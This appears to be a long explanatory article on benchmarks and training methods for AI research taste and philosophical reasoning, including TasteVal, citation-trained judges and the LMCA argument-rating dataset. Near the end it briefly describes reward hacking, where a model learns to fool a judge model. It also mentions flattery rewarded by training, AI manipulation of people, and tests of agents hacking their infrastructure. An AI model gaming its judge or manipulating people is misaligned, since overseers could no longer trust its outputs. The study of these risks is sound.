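Both size and curated data helped. The trained 3-billion-parameter model beat an untrained model ten times its size, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data. But part of the small models' gain has little to do with taste. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training, far below chance, so it must have been choosing by position or failing to give usable answers, and training corrected that.

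Without Tong's citation training, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking came within 1.1 points of the best model that had it. That gap amounts to 11 pairs, too few to say which model is better. The result seems to support general training, though GPT-5.4 may have remembered which test papers became well known, since they were at least a year old. Tong's tests on newer papers compared only the Qwen and Llama models.

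Tests on newer papers matter because a judge of research has to assess papers whose outcomes nobody knows yet. On 904 pairs from 2025, after the training data ended, the Qwen3 model improved from 71.7% to 83.1%. The gains also persisted on papers published after the base models were released, so memorization can't explain them.

Transfer between fields was weaker. When Tong and colleagues trained the same model only on computer science, its accuracy on physics rose by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 when the training data included physics. Training on citations transferred better to peer review. On 611 pairs of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the citation-trained model picked the one with the better review scores 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8%.

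### A tournament of ideas

Because recognising a good idea is easier than coming up with one, Tong and colleagues used a small version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up.

There is no answer key for a new idea, so the reward comes from a tournament. The model writes a group of G ideas about the same paper, and the judge compares each idea with every other. The reward for an idea is its share of wins:

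r = wins / (G − 1)

With eight ideas there are 28 comparisons, and an idea that wins five of its seven earns 5/7, or 0.71.

The researchers trained the 30-billion-parameter model on 4,000 highly cited papers from early 2025. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then voted on which of two models' ideas had more potential impact. The trained model beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time. Training also raised its win rate from 37.5% to 61.0% against GPT-5.2, from 33.0% to 58.5% against GLM-5, and from 20.5% to 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro.

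Most of this improvement didn't depend on citations. When an untrained 4-billion-parameter model judged the tournament instead, the resulting Thinker still beat the original 73.0% of the time. A large part of the training may have taught the model to present ideas in ways that language models rate highly. The voters were also language models, and in some contests they judged their own ideas. Nobody carried out the proposed projects, and *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the ranking of ideas often flipped once researchers had executed them.

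### Predicting the journal

A second paper from March 2026, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, uses the decisions of editors and reviewers. Gong, Li and Zhou sorted journals in eight fields into four tiers of prestige. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, and removed the methods, results, authors and journal. Models had to predict the tier from the pitch.

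Each field's training set contained only about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches. Gong and colleagues used plain supervised fine-tuning, training the model to output the correct tier without any reasoning. On articles published after June 2025, the best model's score in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing. Training three models in all eight fields required about $80 in fees and 72 hours on a data-centre GPU.

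They also recruited people to judge 120 pitches in management:

| Who judged | Correct tier |
| --- | --- |
| 174 junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
| 48 editors and editorial board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| The same editors by majority vote, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| 11 leading AI models, average | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of those models | 38.8% |
| A fine-tuned Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters | 59.2% |

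These results do not show that a small model has better taste than 48 editors. A journal's decision also depends on the methods and results, which the pitches left out. Each editor rated only eight pitches, so a majority vote usually combined about three opinions. Editors barely agreed on the exact tier, though they agreed moderately on which pitches were better.

The leading AI models had a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier, and six of the 11 models never used the bottom tier. But in a separate test, where models only had to say which of two pitches came from the better journal, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before fine-tuning and 84.3% afterwards. These models had therefore already learned a good deal about ranking pitches from general training, and much of what fine-tuning added was where the field sets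 the boundaries between tiers.

Gong and colleagues reply to sceptics that if surface cues were enough, models that had not been fine-tuned would do better than chance, since their training data probably included discussion of journal prestige. This argument is weak because fine-tuning could teach a model which topics and phrases go with which journals. Much of what the models learned did not transfer between fields. A GPT-4.1 model trained on management pitches averaged only 37.9% in the other seven fields.

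The two papers report conflicting results on reasoning. Tong's judge learned by reasoning before each answer, but when Gong and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with written reasoning in management, their model reached only 40.3%. They suggest that people can't break this kind of judgement into steps, so a model learns it better directly from examples. That fits Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge, but the results might also differ because Tong had over 100 times as many examples and used different tasks and reward schemes.

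### Popularity and merit

Citations are easy to criticize. Authors cite a paper because it is famous, because it appeared in a prestigious journal, or because a friend wrote it. Gong and colleagues add that citations take years to accumulate, so an editor can't see them when deciding whether an idea deserves attention.

Tong and colleagues tested some of these worries. Citation training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and on 245 pairs matched by topic, so an author's fame or a broad subject's popularity can't be the whole explanation. The ICLR result also helps address these worries, because reviewers score a submission before it has had time to collect many citations.

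But the judge also got better at predicting Altmetric scores, which measure online attention. Tong and colleagues count this as evidence of general judgement, but it could also happen if the judge had learned to predict popularity. Reviewers and readers may also follow the same fashions. A harder test would use papers that the field ignored for a decade and then came to value.

Journal tiers avoid the long wait but still reflect reputation. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on these tiers may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant paradigms. A model that predicts what a field will reward could be very useful to an editor with 500 submissions, but much less useful to a scientist who thinks the field is wrong.

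The data also comes from finished papers. Tong's abstracts usually report the results, so the judge often knows how the project turned out. Gong's pitches omit the results, which puts the model closer to the position of someone choosing a project, but every pitch describes a project that somebody completed and published.

### Choosing experiments on a budget

A better measure would let a model choose experiments and see what happens. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this with eight open-ended AI research problems, such as training a language model or making one resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, but they published a similar one that they didn't use. In it, the researcher tries to select 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages so that a small model trained on them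 predicts clean text as well as possible.

To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents:

1. The Researcher, which is the model under test, describes an experiment in words.
2. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one GPU and reports the results.
3. The Researcher interprets the report and designs the next experiment.
4. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of GPU time or five days have passed.

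The Researcher sees its score on a validation set, but the final result depends on a hidden test set.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant areas, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each person to study the literature for 4 to 16 hours, then gave them the same Coder and budget. At least two people attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

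The main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed

for reaching the same score. If the expert's final score took 40 hours and the model got there in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results on different tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

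The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores relative to the expert's doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

These trends can both be right because experiments tend to bring diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of GPU time adds 0.1 to a score, and the expert reaches 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2, but after 40 hours it scores only 1.1. A modest improvement in results can therefore look like a large gain in efficiency. The faster trend matters more to someone short of GPUs, but it doesn't mean models' discoveries are getting twice as good every three months.

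### Skill without invention

To see how novel the successful work was, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 final submissions by whether they tuned a known recipe, combined known methods, modified a known method, or invented something absent from the literature. The stronger runs contained more combinations and modifications. None of the submissions counted as an invention, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs.

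Of the human submissions, 20% tuned existing methods, 72% combined them and 8% modified them, so the experts didn't invent any new methods either. The tasks may not leave room for invention, since one GPU and 40 hours are enough to improve a method but perhaps not to develop a new one. These results therefore can't show whether models lack inventiveness that experts have.

The experts still had some better research habits than Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The strongest experts measured how much a result varied across repeats of the same run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, and it seldom used the skill the biologist showed on day two, giving up on an idea partway through.

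Models also depended on having a clear score. In four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the validation data and the scoring rule, so the model had to work out its own measure of progress, as researchers often do. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would compare with people under the same conditions.

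TasteVal does not test the choice of problem. The closest evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The two tests use different standards, but together they suggest that models are further ahead in improving a given project than in deciding which project to start.

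### Judgement in long tasks

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives less favourable results than TasteVal. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They did much worse on challenges that needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of adversaries.

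The dates explain some of the difference. At one doubling every three months, the best model half a year before Opus 5.5 would have had a multiplier of about 0.6, well below the experts. The tasks also differed. METR drew on several benchmarks, information from the companies and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. A TasteVal researcher gets a score after every successful experiment and has no opponent. METR's finding also broadly compares kinds of work, so it can't be converted into a multiplier.

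Pan and colleagues tested individual decisions instead of whole projects. They collected records of agents working on software and AI research, and looked for forks, where an agent had two options and the record later showed which was better. Some forks came from separate attempts at the same task, one of which succeeded. Others came from a single attempt in which the agent chose the wrong option, ran into a failure and changed course. The researchers gave the model under test everything in the record up to the fork and had it choose between the options.

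OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 14 models, scored 59.7% when a question counted only if the model answered it correctly in both orders. The models averaged 62.3% on questions where a decisive fact was already visible. They averaged 21.0% on questions that only substantial further work could settle, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

These scores probably make models look worse than they are. Many forks are places where an agent had already made the wrong choice, and the researchers removed questions that every screening model could answer from the wording alone. A model that usually chooses well could still do badly on such hard cases.

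GPT-5.6 Sol's score changed by only 0.2 points between the lowest and highest reasoning settings. In TasteVal, however, Opus 5.0 became more efficient as it used more tokens. This is probably because a TasteVal researcher can use the time to read papers, analyse earlier results and predict the next one, then test the prediction. At one of Pan's forks, the missing evidence only becomes available later, so thinking for longer doesn't reveal it.

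### Reading about research and doing it

One explanation for models' uneven taste is that they have had too little control over their own exploration. On this argument, a model learns judgement by choosing a direction, following it and seeing how it ends, because reward strengthens whatever produced its choices. During pretraining, a model's predictions don't affect what it reads next. Later training gives it some control, but by then most of the network has settled into predicting other people's text.

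Students may learn what is worth trying by choosing, designing and running a project, whereas carrying out someone else's plan may teach them only how to carry out plans. Richard Held and Alan Hein found something analogous in a 1960s experiment with kittens. One kitten walked around a chamber while its movements carried another past the same scenery in a small gondola. Only the kitten that walked developed normal visual control of its movements.

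If this is right, neither more text nor a dataset of good choices should produce much taste. The citation and journal results count against that strong version of the claim. Tong's judge wrote its own reasoning but never chose a paper to read or an experiment to run, and it still got better at judging later papers. Gong's models only learned to label pitches, yet they did better than the version that practised reasoning.

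Pan and colleagues provide a closer test because their data is about choosing what to do next. They told Qwen3.6-27B the better direction at each fork and had it write out reasoning that led there. They then trained a copy of the same model to produce this reasoning without being told the direction. The forks came from runs by OpenAI's models, so the copy was learning from decisions it hadn't made. After training on only about 195 questions, its accuracy on software tasks it had never seen rose from 30.0% to 47.9%.

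The student's advice also raised another agent's success rate on 41 software tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%, compared with 39.0% when all the advice was correct. But earlier attempts at the same tasks had already revealed which decisions mattered, so the student only had to choose between two known options. A researcher also has to notice that there is a choice to make.

A weaker version of the argument could still be true. Perhaps people and models can learn to recognise good choices by watching others, as students do from a supervisor, but need control over their own work to find options that nobody has suggested. Supporters of the argument are most interested in the taste needed to overturn accepted ideas, as Einstein did when he gave up universal time. Citation counts and journal tiers are poor training signals for this kind of taste because they reward agreement with the field.

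The kitten experiment suggests a direct test. One model would choose experiments and learn from the outcomes, while an identical model would train on the same record without making any of the choices. If the first model then chose better experiments on new problems, the most likely reason would be that it had made its own choices during training. None of these studies made that comparison.

### Why the trend cannot settle the cause

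Models rapidly got better at choosing experiments in TasteVal as they became more capable in general, which is consistent with research taste emerging from scale. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that developers may not yet be training for this skill directly, in which case it would be a by-product. As with the Riemann proof, developers haven't published enough about their training to check this. Between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5, they may have changed model size, pretraining text, reinforcement learning and expert data all at once.

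Comparing the multiplier with general ability doesn't separate these causes either. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted it against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Before GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6 points. That change wouldn't have happened if taste rose with general ability at a constant rate.

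Three explanations fit this curve. Developers might have started training models on research tasks around that time. Gradual progress at each step might have suddenly made long chains of experiments reliable. The argument from agency also predicts an improvement if the newer models had more practice directing their own work.

To separate the effects of scale and training data, a developer would have to train several models from the same base, some with added research records and others with added self-directed practice, and repeat this at different sizes. Tong's Qwen2.5 models come closest to this experiment, since all five sizes were trained on the same kind of citation data and the versions without that training are available for comparison. But they were trained to choose the paper with more citations, which is a much narrower skill than deciding how to use the next 40 hours of GPU time.

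## Philosophical and alignment reasoning rated by experts

A philosopher who accepts a bad argument may never find out, whereas a scientist who picks the wrong experiment usually gets a disappointing result eventually. Mistakes in much of the thinking behind AI alignment can also go unnoticed. Emery Cooper of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research points out that a lot of this thinking concerns AIs more capable than any human, for which there is no obvious comparison, and that people may have to get some of it right the first time.

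Few people reason well about philosophy and alignment, and they disagree about who belongs in that group. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. Those experts also disagree about which existing research is good. The skill is therefore rare in text, partly unwritten, and hard to check.

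### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) rate arguments instead of conclusions because the questions have no answer key. They assume that people can often agree on how good an argument is while disagreeing about its conclusion.

Nobody knows whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but utilitarians and their opponents can both see when an objection does not address the position being defended. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and says she is only considering a finite world. If Bob objects that the theory breaks down with infinite amounts of happiness, he has missed her position. If he objects that our intuitions about the trolley problem depend on more than the consequences, he attacks something central, though his objection will always rely on intuition. Cooper and colleagues add that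 philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important.

By August 2026, their Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset had 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. The position texts range from a single line to long essays and cover subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Many come from books, blogs and philosophy coursework. Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, and other researchers independently rated some of the same ones.

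Raters score each argument from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

| Scale | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the point under attack |
| Strength | How successfully the argument attacks that point |
| Correctness | How far its claims are true |
| Clarity | How unambiguous it is after careful reading |
| Dead weight | How much of it has nothing to do with criticising the position |
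| Single issue | How far it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Rating a short position and argument takes 5 to 15 minutes, and *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* mentions some ratings that took more than half an hour. At ten minutes each, 2,140 ratings would take about 360 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work, not counting any discussion.

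### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to refute the common view that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to the position, both premises are purely descriptive, because one is about what somebody believes and the other is about whether her beliefs are true. The conclusion is moral and follows logically from them.

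One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 is only a claim about what someone believes, so even a person who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it.

Another critique is that, for the argument to work, premise 2 has to mean, among other things, that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. This is a moral claim, so the argument starts from an "ought" after all. The experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

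Claude Opus 4 rated the bad critique 0.9. In its reasoning, the model correctly wrote that premise 1 describes a belief, which defeats the critique. But it didn't apply that fact, and concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through what Aunt Dahlia believes.

The mistake is easy to make because the usual diagnosis, a hidden "ought" among the premises, is correct here except for the location. Philosophers have written a great deal about this problem, so a lack of text about it is an unlikely cause. The model needed to check whether a standard objection fitted an unusual case.

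Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking very much. When they put a few rated examples in the prompt, models could reason more thoroughly and avoided some of these errors, so at least part of the problem is elicitation.

### How far the experts agree

All of this depends on the ratings measuring more than one person's taste. To check, four researchers independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, with instructions to change a rating only for a reason and not because others disagreed.

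By the end, the raters had narrowed the vast majority of their large disagreements to within 0.3, and only three remained large. They also agreed closely on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion, as the dataset's premise predicts.

Most disagreements between raters came from how they read a text or how much they assumed. For example, one position is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. One critique of this position relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for some particular person. It looks fairly strong at face value, but a rater who also considers the known objections to that view might score the critique much lower.

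Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123, on a measure that combines the errors on the different scales. After she rechecked them, the difference fell to 0.077. GPT-5, the best model at the time, scored 0.169. A single pass by one expert is therefore too noisy to be a very good answer key, and a second look removes more than a third of the error.

The raters knew each other's work and had time to talk, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared way of thinking. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. A model that perfectly matches a group of experts' ratings will also reproduce any mistakes those experts share.

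### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined LMCA with two smaller benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Weight | What it tests | Estimated ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMCA | 60% | Rating arguments as experts do | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Consistency, with 567 checks | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Decision theory, with 407 multiple-choice questions | About 100 |

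On each, 0 corresponds to guessing. The LMCA score, as Epoch AI explains, is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. Its ceiling is only 85 because the experts' ratings are noisy. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

ACCoRD tests whether the probabilities or preferences a model gives are consistent with each other. For example, one copy of the model estimates the probability of A and another estimates the probability of both A and B, which should be no higher. Inconsistency is good evidence of a mistake, but a model can also be consistent and mistaken. DTBench contains questions about decisions in which somebody has predicted what the model will do, or in which the model interacts with near-copies of itself.

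Claude Opus 5 had the highest LMCA score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Opus 5.5, the strongest model in TasteVal, had not yet been released. The best scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 with no sign of levelling off, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate in about a year.

Models have nearly saturated DTBench, where Anthropic's Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly, so most of the remaining gap must come from the other two parts. DTBench is also the part most like an ordinary exam, since two specialists agreed on the answers to its questions. This fits the idea that models improve fastest where someone can check the answer, though the DTBench questions may be easier.

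### A skill that rises with the others

General ability has followed a similar path. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index of general capabilities has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. So models got better at judging philosophical arguments while they were also getting better at nearly everything else.

Cooper and colleagues had seen reasons in 2025 to expect otherwise. Pretraining text presumably contains both good and bad conceptual reasoning, so a stronger base model might be able to imitate either. Later training to please users might make a model a worse critic, and safety training might make it reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. They tested this with a ranking error. For two critiques of the same position, with expert scores r_i > r_j, the error is

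- 0 if the model also prefers critique i
- (r_i − r_j)/2 if the model rates them equally
- r_i − r_j if the model prefers critique j

They averaged this over pairs and then over positions. With Cooper's scores, the penalty is a full point for preferring the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument to the good one, but only 0.02 for reversing two critiques scored 0.45 and 0.43.

| Model | Ranking error |
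| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

In general, newer models beat older ones from the same company, and larger versions beat smaller ones. This favours the view that the skill improves along with other skills. If it depended on specialised data that developers had no commercial reason to collect, it should have lagged behind or not improved.

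As with research taste, though, the trend can't show that scale is the cause, because companies may have bought rated arguments without disclosing it while they trained bigger models. Where the sizes are public, the effect of size is hard to see. Two versions of Qwen3 from the same release, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, had errors of 0.142 and 0.139, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

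Scores on the index also depend on something besides general ability. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, yet Opus 5 did better on the index. Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash lead their companies' models on many other benchmarks but not on this one. Differences in later training are a plausible cause.

### Training a judge on a few hundred ratings

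Experiments that change the training data but keep the base model fixed give clearer evidence. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, describes one such experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters.

LMCA has few written comments to accompany its ratings, and writing out good reasoning is much more demanding for an expert than giving a score. The researchers therefore trained on the scores alone. They asked the model to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without any written reasoning. Before it answers, the model assigns a probability p_d to each digit d, and its rating is the average

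rating = Σ d × p_d

If they had trained only this average, the model could have rated a middling critique by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. They instead gave it a bell-shaped target. If y is the expert's rating on the same scale, the target probability of each digit is

q_d proportional to e^(−(d − y)² / (2σ²))

where σ sets the width of the bell. Training reduces the cross-entropy, −Σ q_d log p_d. For an expert rating of 7, an answer of 6 or 8 costs the model little and an answer of 1 costs it a lot. This suits ratings that are themselves uncertain.

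The researchers trained a rank-16 adapter, a small add-on to the model, for three epochs (passes through the training data). They did this with five different splits of the dataset into training and test critiques, and the error on the test critiques fell in all five. Training closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

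Three epochs turned out to be too few. On one of the five divisions, the researchers trained for twelve epochs, and the error fell by about half:

| Training | Critiques | Error in English | Error in Mandarin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| 3 epochs | 343 | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| 12 epochs | 262 | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

After twelve epochs, the model performed better on critiques it had never seen, using fewer examples. It improved even though it reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly, which would normally be a warning sign of memorisation. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, since the longer run covered only one split of the data.

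The researchers conclude that models are "pretty under-elicited" on conceptual reasoning, and a rough calculation supports this. If each rating could take 100 values, 343 ratings contain at most 343 × log₂(100), or about 2,300 bits, as much as 285 characters of plain text. That is too little to teach a model philosophical judgement from scratch, so the model must have already been able to follow the arguments, and it mostly learned from the ratings what to do with that ability.

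This is strong evidence that a small curated dataset can help even when no answer key exists, but it comes from a single base model. Repeating the training on models of several sizes would show whether the latent ability depends on scale.

### Content or style

A short instruction could also be a bad one. An instruction of 285 characters could tell the model to stop favouring fluent, confident prose, and this alone might improve its scores. Cooper and colleagues warned about this in 2025. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong and have a recognisable style. A judge could therefore do well by guessing who wrote each critique.

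The errors of the original Qwen fit this explanation. In one test set, the researchers looked at the critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless, with ratings of 0.1 or less:

| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Average score from the original model | Scored 0.9 or more by the original model | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
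| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Most of the gain from training came from rejecting weak critiques, most of which were written by models. However, the dataset includes some model-written critiques because other judge models had overrated them, so these were probably harder to recognize as weak than a typical bad critique.

The researchers tested whether style explained the trained model's advantage by paraphrasing the test critiques. The model kept its advantage, and each paraphrase got nearly the same rating as the original critique. When they translated the critiques into Mandarin, the model trained for three epochs did worse than the original model on two of the five divisions, but the model trained for twelve epochs improved almost as much as it had in English.

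These checks rule out reliance on particular English phrases, but not on cues that survive rewriting and translation, such as a critique's length, how many objections it makes or whether it gives a concrete example. A harder test would keep all of these the same and change only the logic. The two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument come close to this. They begin in nearly the same way and both concern a hidden "ought", but one faults the wrong premise. An expert could make more such pairs by introducing an error into one step of each strong critique.

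### Whether longer reasoning helps

Giving models more time to think, which might be enough if they can already judge an argument, had mixed effects in a 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues. They compared pairs of models with and without a "thinking" mode, which lets a model reason at length before it answers. Thinking lowered the ranking error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. The differences were generally small compared with the margins of error. The researchers suspected that companies had trained this mode mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the benefits hadn't spread to philosophy.

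The judge experiment gave a more favourable result for a newer model:

| Model | Error without written reasoning | Error with written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 |

Reasoning reduced Opus 4.8's error by 23% and Qwen's by only 8%. The two studies compared different things, so these results don't show that models have since learned to think productively about philosophy. The 2025 models wrote out an analysis even without the thinking mode, as Opus 4 did for Aunt Dahlia, whereas the later models without reasoning gave only a number. The later test was also small.

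Still, longer reasoning should be able to help here, because the three lines of Aunt Dahlia's argument contain everything a model needs to find its flaw. By contrast, when agents had to choose between two directions in a research task, extra thinking hardly improved their choices, because the decisive evidence often didn't exist yet.

### Judging an argument and producing one

Being good at judging arguments doesn't necessarily make someone good at original philosophy. LMCA gives the model a position and an objection to it, and the model only has to rate the objection. Original work requires finding the objection, or noticing that everyone is asking the wrong question. The Conceptual Reasoning Index currently measures only judging.

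Cooper and colleagues also have a method for scoring arguments that models write. One model writes a new argument against a position. A second model then rates it using the rubric and the existing arguments against that position, along with their expert ratings. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add this skill to the index.

Raters of the dataset occasionally saw a model make a correct point, seemingly by accident, and then show that it hadn't understood the point. About half of the critiques in the 2025 version came from models. Most of these were weak, but the selection method makes them a poor guide to what models usually produce.

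A trained judge model could help a model learn to write better arguments. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives as one reason for optimism that philosophy doesn't require interaction with the physical world. A model could write thousands of arguments in the month a biologist waits for one experiment. That is more than experts can grade, but a judge model could grade them all and supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

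A model trained on the judge's scores could learn to fool the judge. After its own training, the judge gave none of the 58 worthless model-written critiques a very high score, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. If the rate is 1% and a model makes 16 bad attempts at a hard question, there is a 15% chance that at least one gets a very high score. The method DeepSeek used reinforces a success most strongly when it is the only one among the 16 attempts, so training would reinforce whatever kind of bad argument the judge overrates. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* proposes this kind of training as the next experiment and expects such reward hacking to be a major challenge.

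### Whether the skill comes by default

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects that sufficiently advanced AIs will be able to do philosophy in ways that people would endorse on reflection. An AI that is better than humans at everything is, by definition, better at this too. He worries more about whether AIs will be disposed to reason this way when it matters.

His main example is manipulation. An advanced AI might predict very accurately how a person will react to each way of phrasing something. It would then have to decide which phrasings are manipulative in situations that no human has faced. It can't always ask, because how it phrases the question may determine the answer. An AI could also understand perfectly what people would call manipulation and still not care about avoiding it.

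Carlsmith therefore expects scale to produce the skill in the long run. But he adds that people may want help from AIs that are well short of superhuman, and at that stage the skill may require specialised data and a lot of unglamorous work. LMCA scores cover this intermediate period, and they show that the skill is developing, but not that it will develop before people need it.

For the same reason, Carlsmith would start with the parts of alignment research that are easier to evaluate. He sorts research into three kinds:

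- work that improves a number, such as a model's rate of cheating on tests
- normal science, where experiments and mathematics keep ideas in check
- conceptual research, where people have to rely on "just thinking about it"

AIs that can do the empirical work safely could run a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate the conceptual work. For instance, researchers could train a model only on the easiest problems and test it on a second, harder level that they can also mark. The result would be evidence about how well the model generalises to a third level that they can't mark. This plan needs less expert philosophy at the start, but it assumes that a model's behaviour on questions researchers can mark is a good guide to its behaviour on questions they can't.

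Philosophy may be the hardest field in which to check reasoning against results. A forecaster can practise on old predictions whose outcomes are now known, and an engineer can test a safety argument on a system where failure does little harm. Carlsmith observes that ethics never produces such a result. Philosophers can learn which views became popular, but a popular view can still be wrong.

Some alignment researchers think that training AIs on philosophy textbooks and papers, a common proposal for making them better at philosophy, would do little good. They accept that some academic philosophy is worth learning from, but picking it out already requires good philosophical judgement, and a finished text leaves out much of what its author did. They also doubt that anyone knows what the training should aim at. On one view, philosophy is the attempt to solve confusing problems that have no established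 method, so a textbook has no standard procedure to teach.

Companies have probably included many of these books and papers in pretraining already, so adding them again would mostly change how much weight they get. Carlsmith would rather have examples of philosophy in practice, where someone has to extend a concept or principle to a new case. Recordings of philosophers arguing with each other would be one source. He also expects training in related skills, including mathematics, legal analysis and forecasting, to help.

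LMCA addresses the shortage by taking many of its positions from ordinary books and blogs and asking experts only to rate the objections. The judge experiment suggests that an hour of expert time may be more useful for rating objections than for writing another essay, at least when the goal is to teach a model to judge.

### Whether better philosophy favours safety

According to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for applicants to a research fellowship, Oesterheld's group works on this to improve skills that are good for the future but that companies' usual training won't improve much. That training might even make those skills worse, for example by rewarding flattery.

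This strategy depends on the order in which models gain abilities. Suppose models would learn to automate AI research in 24 months and to judge safety arguments reliably in 27. A dataset that brought these dates forward to 23.5 and 22 months would give everyone two weeks less to prepare, but models could help with safety before they could automate AI research.

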